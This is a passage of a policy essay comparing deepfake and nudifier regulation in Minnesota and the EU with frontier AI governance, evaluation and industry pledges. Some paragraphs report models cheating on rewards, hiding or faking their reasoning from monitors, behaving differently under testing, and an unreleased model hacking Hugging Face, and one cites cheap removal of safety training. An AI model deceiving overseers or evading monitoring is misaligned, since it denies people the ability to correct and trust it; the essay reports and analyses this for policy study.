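DeepNude had shown the same thing on a smaller scale. Its makers withdrew the app in June 2019, within days of the first press reports, saying the world was not ready for it. A survey by Ajder and colleagues found that by that autumn other people were repackaging the program and offering it through code repositories and file-sharing sites.

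Openness also let outsiders check training data for illegal material. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected child abuse images listed in LAION-5B, the public dataset from which Stability's developers drew their training pictures. LAION, the organisation behind it, took the dataset down. This check was possible only because the dataset was public, and nobody outside OpenAI or Google could have done the same with their data.

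### Duties along the supply chain

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drew a policy from this history in *Combatting Deepfakes* (2024). Miotti directs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The paper describes a supply chain that runs from a few companies that develop models, make them available or rent out computing power to the billions of people who could make a deepfake. Laws that punish only the maker of a deepfake apply only to that last group. Miotti and Wasil would instead require everyone along the chain to take reasonable measures against the creation and spread of deepfakes.

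For a sexual deepfake of a classmate, this could mean that the developer keeps explicit pictures out of the training data, the website that distributes the model refuses variants made to copy a real person, and the cloud company closes the account of a nudifier app that runs on its servers. Each step would catch some of what the earlier ones missed, and the pupil who made the picture would still be liable.

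These measures depend on other companies in the supply chain adopting them too. Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models, banned models that generate images of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. 404 Media reported that summer that users had copied thousands of them to another host, Hugging Face. A law covering both sites would have worked better than one company's policy, but it would still have missed files on home computers, where people can run the models without a cloud company.

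Ball's objection to liability for toolmakers also applies. A general image model has many lawful uses, and a developer who fears being sued for any of its users' crimes may withdraw it or refuse harmless requests. Requiring only "reasonable measures" is meant to prevent this, but a regulator or court must then decide what is reasonable. Devin Nunes made this complaint when Citron proposed the same word for platforms. The EU and Minnesota have given different answers.

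### Minnesota's ban

The Take It Down Act does not restrict nudifiers themselves, but American officials had already used general law against such services. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudifier websites, mainly under California's unfair competition law.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, in force from 1 August 2026, is the first state law to ban nudification services themselves. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program must not let users "nudify" pictures with it or do it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating a picture to show an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person pictured. The law also bans advertising such services.

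The person shown can sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a service with 100 users could owe $50 million. These penalties go to organisations that help victims of crime.

The Minnesota Legislature exempted programs that depend on the user's technical skill, which protects ordinary photo editors. It defined skill as substantial individual skill and judgement in shaping the result, so the exemption may also cover someone who installs an open image model at home and trains it on a face. The definition of nudifying contains no exception for consent, so if a woman used an app to make a nude picture of herself, the app's owner would appear to be in breach.

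xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. The lawsuit could test how far states may go in regulating AI, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*. Minnesota replied in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that state legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" that let such images proliferate.

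Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, denying xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a longer injunction on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, reports that the ruling emphasised the state's interest, which xAI did not dispute, and xAI's delay. Lawmakers had passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, and xAI sued almost three months after it became law on 7 May. Frank inferred from the delay that xAI did not fear irreparable harm.

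The federal appeals court in St. Louis disagreed about the injunction and on 2 October put the law on hold while xAI's case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The law had been in force for two months. No court has yet decided whether it is constitutional.

xAI also told the appeals court that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudified pictures of real people. The statute doesn't mention protections. xAI could argue that a company which blocks such requests doesn't "allow" the ones that get through, but the wording leaves that to a judge, with up to half a million dollars depending on each picture.

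### The European Union's ban

The EU's ban on nudifiers has applied since 2 December 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Legislators added it to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package meant mainly to lighten the Act. The package also postponed the duties on high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a civil society group that studies automated systems, supported the ban because existing law, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly deals with how nudified images spread on platforms.

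The prohibited output is a realistic image, video or audio recording of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. A parallel clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Because few general-purpose image tools are incapable of such output, the European Union added a test for providers. A provider may not put a system on the market if either of these descriptions fits it:

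- Generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, **and** the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

An app sold for undressing people in photographs is ruled out by its purpose, whatever filters it has, unless it can reliably collect and prove the consent of the person shown. For a general image generator, the judgment depends on the provider's safeguards if ordinary users can type a prompt that usually produces nude pictures of a named person, because that outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. A single result that nobody can repeat wouldn't count.

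The drafters listed possible safeguards in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation. These include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent generation of the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider who meets that standard doesn't break the law whenever a determined user gets around the safeguards, a defence that Minnesota did not clearly give xAI.

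The ban applies to deployers, the professional users of a system, only when they use it to make such material. An advertising agency may therefore keep using a generator with poor safeguards for lawful work. A pupil who uses one at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is not a deployer under the AI Act, so that case falls under national criminal law.

| | Minnesota | European Union |
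|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Owners of sites, apps and programs, and advertisers | Providers, and deployers who act on purpose |
| Consent of the person shown | No exception | Makes the picture lawful |
| Good safeguards | Not mentioned | A defence, unless nudifying is the tool's purpose |
| Tools that need skill | Exempt | Outside the safeguards test if users must make significant technical changes |
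| Maximum penalty | $500,000 per access, download or use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Position on 5 December 2026 | On hold during xAI's lawsuit | In force for three days |

The EU's ban would probably not have stopped most of what Grok posted in January 2026. It covers realistic pictures that show a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and a picture of a woman standing in an ordinary bikini shows neither. Minnesota's ban depends on what counts as an intimate part, which another state law defines. The EU's ban could cover the sexual pictures that Grok's separate app produced, if they were realistic and showed real people who had not consented.

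The EU test is hardest to apply to open models. Deleting a filter by changing one line of code is probably not a significant technical modification, so a developer who published a model like Stable Diffusion today with only that filter as a safeguard would be at risk. Training the model on 20 pictures of a classmate might count as significant, but the regulation doesn't define the term. Under the recital, whether corrective measures are reasonable also depends on how the developer distributes the system, with open-source releases given as an example. This is fair, since no developer can update strangers' copies, but it leaves developers of open models with the lightest duty to correct misuse, even though misuse of those models is the hardest to correct.

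### When control at source can work

These cases suggest that developers can restrict a tool effectively under three conditions. Only a few developers must be able to make it, because a single one who refuses to cooperate can supply everyone. It must be expensive to reproduce, or others will soon copy what a careful developer withholds. And users must be unable to remove its safeguards. If the first two conditions hold, developers can decide whether to release the tool, but if they publish it with safeguards that users can remove, they can't reverse that decision.

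| Tool | Few developers? | Costly to reproduce? | Safeguards users can't remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping code, 2018 | No, hobbyists shared it | No, a gaming computer was enough | It had none |
| GPT-2, 2019 | More than five groups within six months | About $50,000 | Not after release |
| Open image models, 2022 | Few could train one, but anyone could adapt it | About $600,000 to train, almost nothing to copy | No |
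| Closed frontier models, 2026 | A handful | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Mostly, while the model stays on the company's servers |

Face-swapping code meets none of these conditions, so a June 2019 ban on publishing it would have come too late, as Stewart suspected. Citron's and Watts's proposals, which dealt with platforms and genuine footage, suited that tool better. A law could still have targeted companies that sold face-swapping as an easy service, since most people who wanted a fake in 2019 could not have made one themselves.

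Open image models met the cost condition until their release in August 2022. Later rules can therefore affect the next model, the websites that distribute variants and the commercial nudifiers, which need customers, advertising and a way to take payments. They can't affect someone who already has a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and wants to avoid detection. The things they can reach are still worth regulating, because a schoolchild is far more likely to use an app than to install a model.

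In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a downloadable Meta chatbot, without making it noticeably worse at other tasks. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts relevant to biological weapons before training, and the model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. It could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied in a prompt. Stability had also filtered the training data for its second version, but an unfiltered predecessor was already in circulation.

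Some developers now assume that users will remove the safeguards. Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2, its researchers trained a version to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still fell short of the company's closed model o3, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. This is a better test than GPT-2 got, because it measures what a hostile user could do with the model before release instead of relying on monitoring forums for misuse afterward. But comparing the model with existing ones has the same weakness as before, because it shows only whether the new release is worse than the last one.

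Closed frontier models come closest to meeting all three conditions. Developers can watch requests, suspend accounts and change the filters overnight. But users still find prompts that get round the filters, and if a thief copied the model's file, the developer would lose control just as if it had published the model. Closed tools are also safe only if the company wants them to be, as the Grok case shows. X restricted Grok's public account within days of the scandal, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model, but the company could have prevented the flood and did not.

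### Models that companies keep inside

In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, a more drastic step than OpenAI took with GPT-2. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought companies should stop training new ones, while others believed the problems could be fixed.

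The reasons go beyond OpenAI's 2019 worry about what people would do with the model. Employees in 2026 also worried about what the models themselves do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, has made models more capable but also better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers used to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but the sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid it or produced a misleading cover story. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

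Withholding a model from release addresses misuse by the public but does little about this second danger. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. A model that staff use for research has access to the company's computers whether or not customers can buy it.

Anthropic made the same point in its reply, with a spokesperson saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The company said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company committed to withholding a particular model. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

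The accounts come from anonymous insiders, who may be more worried than their colleagues, and outsiders can't check their claims by inspecting the models. But neither company denied the debate, and both described changes consistent with it.

Withholding a model also has a drawback that GPT-2's critics would recognise. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, so withholding such a model would deprive scientists elsewhere of a very useful tool. One proposal is to let outsiders use such models only through products for particular fields, such as science or business. That would resemble the months in 2019 when OpenAI shared GPT-2 with selected partners. Those partners measured how persuasive the model was and turned it into a propaganda writer, and they produced most of what the public learned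 about its dangers. If a model were never shared outside the company, employees would have to do that work themselves and then persuade their own executives to act on the findings.

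## Whether the lessons apply to general AI systems

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 and the argument over unreleased models in 2026 look alike, so it is tempting to use the older episode as a guide to the newer one. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, expected that learning to respond to fake media would prepare society for later AI capabilities. The argument has three steps:

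- Governments dealt with synthetic media early enough that we can now see how many of their policies turned out.
- General AI systems resemble synthetic media in the features that made those policies succeed or fail.
- The same policies will therefore probably succeed or fail for general AI systems too.

The first step of the argument mostly holds, though some of the outcomes are only months old. The weakest step is the claim that general AI systems resemble synthetic media. Both are built with neural networks, but that isn't enough for the lessons to carry over. The Take It Down Act probably passed because victims could speak for themselves and the law had a gap, so its success is a guide only where similar conditions hold.

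### Likenesses

Both technologies are dual-use, with harmless and harmful purposes served by the same tool. Clark wrote that the methods for faking media also help people analyse health data and design custom-fit medical devices, and that it was hard to block one kind of output without holding back other research. Frontier models are a stronger case, because a single model does all of these things. A model that can find a security flaw for the company that runs a website can find the same flaw for a thief. Nudifiers are an exception because they have essentially one use, so Minnesota and the EU could write bans aimed at them. A government that banned a frontier model would also lose everything else the model does.

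Synthetic media and general AI systems also both improve quickly. Two weeks after the deepfake hearing, Clark told the House Science Committee in a second *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) that the computing power behind leading AI research projects had grown 300,000-fold in six years. The usual improvement in computer chips would have given a 12-fold increase. He added that people are bad at imagining what such growth leads to. The deepfake rules of 2019 soon became outdated.

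Officials had little evidence when they first proposed rules on synthetic media. OpenAI suspected that people would misuse GPT-2, but Clark admitted that it was unclear how to gather evidence about the threat systematically, or how to weigh the threat against the benefits of release. There is far more evidence about frontier models in 2026, but companies keep much of it private.

Some of the same people took part in both debates. Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Will Hurd, who questioned him in 2019, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. The House Intelligence Committee lists Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, as present at the 2019 hearing. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Krishnamoorthi opened a 2025 House hearing with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a "rogue AI army". Clark was again a witness. This overlap may explain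 why proposals for frontier AI resemble those for deepfakes, but it is not evidence that the ideas suit the new problem.

### Differences

Deepfakes mostly harmed one pupil or one company at a time. Legislators could learn from each case, and Congress passed its law less than two years after Elliston Berry's classmate made fake nudes of her. Learning this way is much harder if the first case is a pandemic that somebody started with an engineered virus, or a model that has escaped its operators' control. However, general AI systems also cause frequent, smaller harms, such as fraud and the images Grok made. The difference is therefore in the kind of harm, not the technology, and lessons about responding to victims should still apply to the smaller harms.

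Frontier AI also has fewer developers. Hobbyists could build deepfake software, but only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model. This makes frontier AI easier to regulate, at least until somebody publishes or steals a model.

American law also treats rules on synthetic media differently from rules on frontier AI. Courts struck down California's election law because it punished speech for its content, whereas a rule that a company must test a model for dangerous skills regulates conduct. But the distinction is not always clear. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of speech, because the state was compelling them to speak. Frontier transparency laws also require companies to publish information, so a developer could try the same argument.

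Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, doubts that general AI needs separate treatment. She argues that the harms are old ones at a new scale, that waiting for a future general intelligence is an excuse for inaction, and that each industry's regulator should cover the AI used in that industry. Regulating by industry works well for a model that designs drugs, since drug regulators already exist, but less well for a model that acts against its operators, because no industry's regulator is responsible for that risk.

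### Measure capabilities before legislating

Clark had been asking for better measurement of AI since before the deepfake hearing. In an earlier *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), he named it as one of three priorities to a subcommittee that Hurd chaired. In June 2019 he asked the Intelligence Committee for government staff dedicated to measuring AI progress in areas that matter to national security. He then told the Science Committee that the country needed the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service for AI, and suggested that NIST, the federal standards agency, could build tests for bias.

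In November 2023, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute and the United States announced one inside NIST. Both institutes test frontier models, and both have since been renamed. Their design is close to what Clark described, though the success of ChatGPT probably did more to create them than any testimony.

Much of the best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its main measure is the time horizon. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a curve for each AI system, predicting the chance of success from the human time $t$:

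$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ were 1, a system with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours. Two people can therefore quote very different task lengths for the same system if they require different success rates.

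*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest finding that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

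Outside analysts have checked METR's time horizons, and the pace of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

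A broader objection is that tasks with checkable answers are unlike real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also discusses critics' suggestions that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone and that Anthropic's models may be well ahead. If the critics are right, the gap is smaller, but it could still be large.

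Access is a harder problem than statistics. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 that relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to a checklist. In autumn 2026 METR worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. In 2019 Clark thought a government could follow the field by reading papers and published code. Today the strongest models are unreleased, and companies set the terms on which outside evaluators see them.

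The history of deepfakes doesn't support a rule that measurement must come first, since nobody needed a benchmark to know that a fake nude of a 14-year-old was harmful. Measuring first makes most sense for a harm that nobody has suffered yet, because no victims can describe it.

### Share threat information between companies

Clark wanted platforms to warn each other about fakes, and suggested that platforms and news organisations privately share the models they use to make and detect them. The clearest success has been a simpler scheme, StopNCII, which a British helpline for victims of intimate image abuse has run since 2021. It lets a person turn an image into a digital fingerprint on their own device. Participating platforms receive only the fingerprint and block matching uploads. This works because the fingerprint reveals nothing that the image's owner or a company wants to hide.

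Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a comparable channel in 2023 when they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies also publish reports on misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had attacked about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully, using Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work.

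That report gave governments a documented case of something many had only predicted, which is strong evidence for sharing. But some security specialists complained that it lacked the technical details potential victims would need to check their own systems. Like OpenAI's reports on election interference, it also covers only what the company could see.

Competition is a bigger obstacle to sharing information about general AI systems than it was for deepfakes. Platforms lose little by telling each other about a fake video, whereas a developer who describes a dangerous new capability may also tell rivals how to build it. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies will be most reluctant to share the information that matters most. Sharing it confidentially with a government agency would avoid part of this problem.

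### Studies and pledges before duties

In the United States and the EU, studies and voluntary promises about synthetic media mostly came before binding rules, and frontier AI has followed a similar order. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House they would test their models before release, share information about risks and develop watermarks for AI-made audio and images. Researchers led by Jennifer Wang later scored what 16 companies had disclosed about keeping such promises. The average score was a little over half the available points, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models' files from theft.

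California turned some of these promises into law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers, and asked a group of experts to study the subject. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The largest companies had already published such frameworks, so the Act mainly stops them from quietly abandoning theirs.

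The federal government still relies on pledges. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. At a meeting on 3 December the companies accepted a set of deadlines, which are listed in a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place.

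| Date | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

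The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, but it calls for an outside audit, which California's Act does not require. It also sets dates that outsiders can check, which the EU's 2018 disinformation code mostly lacked.

Pledges can also be used to fend off legal requirements. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, and the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a proposal for a single federal standard. The proposal was to leave state child-safety laws in place, again giving special treatment to the harm that persuaded Congress to act on deepfakes. Open Magazine reports that the White House has considered giving the accord legal force. If a federal law did that and also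 overrode state laws, the result could be stricter or weaker than California's Act, depending on the penalties.

Barrington sees voluntary commitments as part of a familiar industry strategy for avoiding regulation, and prefers narrow binding rules such as the 2024 federal restriction on robocalls with AI voices. The record gives her some support, since the studies that Congress ordered in 2019 and 2020 did not lead to an election law, and China imposed binding duties without waiting for pledges. Studies and pledges often come first, but this order varies by government, and binding duties may not follow.

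### Forecasts err more on date than on kind

This lesson is only half true even of deepfakes. Forecasts that someone would try a technique mostly came true, sometimes late. But forecasts of a market-moving fake of an executive, a riot set off by a synthetic file and a wholly invented event had not come true by December 2026, so they may have been wrong about the kind of harm, not just the timing.

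Forecasts of frontier AI progress have been both too fast and too slow. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, as Greenblatt (2025) explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a later mistake in the opposite direction by a METR staff member, who forecast that at the end of 2026 AI agents would still fail about half of 24-hour tasks. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and the forecast looked too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the abandoned forecast, although it was measured on a harder set of tasks.

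The most consequential current forecast concerns AI that does AI research. METR estimated that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the findings moved him strongly towards believing that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards believing that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

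Restated in the form used for the 2019 warnings, these claims are much easier to test than most of what Congress heard.

| Claim | Date | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research at a leading company | Before November 2027, on the naive extrapolation | An evaluator with inside access finds that research continues at full speed without human researchers |
| Progress then accelerates towards superintelligence | None given | Capabilities improve ever faster while computing power stays fixed |
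| AI helps novices do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon | None given | Novices with AI do better than novices without it in a randomised trial |

Hong and colleagues (2026) have already run a trial of the last kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting a series of real laboratory tasks related to building a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put its success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet group's, though the data also fit anything from a slight disadvantage to more than double the success rate.

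The trial measures marginal risk directly, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan could only estimate it for election deepfakes in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

A small marginal risk also matters more when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack that could kill a million, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1.4 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise by 4,000, yet no affordable trial could detect the change. An election fake that costs less to make but persuades almost nobody does not carry a similar small chance of catastrophe. A low marginal risk is therefore reassuring about political deepfakes, but it is not enough to rule out serious danger from biological weapons.

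The same asymmetry changes the consequences of predicting the wrong date. Deepfake rules that came too early targeted outdated software, but a rule meant to prevent an irreversible harm is useless if it comes too late. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. Hong and colleagues found little benefit from models of that period, but precautions against this kind of harm can be reasonable even when it turns out to be further off than expected.

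### Expert codes fill in vague law

The safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code adds detail to the AI Act's brief requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks. It names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models, and report serious incidents by set deadlines. Experts can update both this code and the code on marking synthetic content without amending the law.

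The code still needs interpreting after it is written. According to Uuk, the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that studying how people use a released model can count towards their duty to monitor it. Participants also discussed marginal-risk clauses, under which a company could consider releasing a riskier model if its competitors had begun deploying unsafe ones. The AI Office said that companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures.

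These clauses use marginal risk in a worrying way because they compare a company's model with its rivals' models, so one reckless release could lower the standard for everyone. The laboratory trial instead compared AI with the internet, which no AI company controls. A careful company that holds back while others don't may, however, achieve nothing except losing influence. But the company that wants to release its model also judges whether its rivals are unsafe, so the AI Office's conditions matter a great deal.

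Experts also had an easier job with synthetic media, because a provider can test whether a watermark survives compression by compressing some files. There is no agreed test for whether a model will act against its operators, and a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A code can therefore only require the best method available. The Commission could not fine general-purpose developers until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet about how well the safety chapter works.

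### ControlAI's deepfake campaign

ControlAI campaigned first on deepfakes and then on superintelligent AI. From December 2023 to June 2024 it sought a deepfake ban that would cover the whole supply chain, the policy Miotti and Wasil set out. It gathered support from 64 British legislators, drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and built a coalition mostly of groups outside AI safety, according to its *Campaign against Deepfakes*. In March 2025 it began telling legislators directly that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

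Alfour (2026), who devised the newer campaign, explains the change in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*. Alfour says ControlAI began with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, partly to get its funding going. Policy experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and recommended "current issues" instead. Alfour says they were wrong, because in little more than a year ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and 112 of them backed its call for binding regulation.

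One critic, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied under it that the deepfake campaign was misleading. He thought that it exaggerated the harm with cherry-picked statistics and that ControlAI's real motive was probably to slow AI down. He also said that if AI posed no risk of extinction, regulating it heavily because of deepfakes would not pass a cost-benefit test. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading, pointing to its claims about sexual abuse, fraud and identity theft, and asked Habryka for the cost-benefit analysis.

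Much of this depends on whether ControlAI was sincere. If it thought deepfakes were bad enough to justify a ban, it was campaigning honestly on two problems, but if it mainly wanted a precedent for stopping frontier AI, it should have told legislators so. The campaign page describes real harms, and Alfour's remark about funding shows mixed motives but not bad faith.

Another critic doubted that the newer campaign had achieved much. By this critic's count, only about 35 of the 112 were members of the House of Commons, and a motion about chatbots and children had attracted 33. The critic looked up five signatories and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, Grok and data centres. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that concern about deepfakes does not by itself lead to concern about frontier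 AI. A better test would compare the later frontier AI votes of the 64 legislators who backed the deepfake ban with those of similar colleagues who did not.
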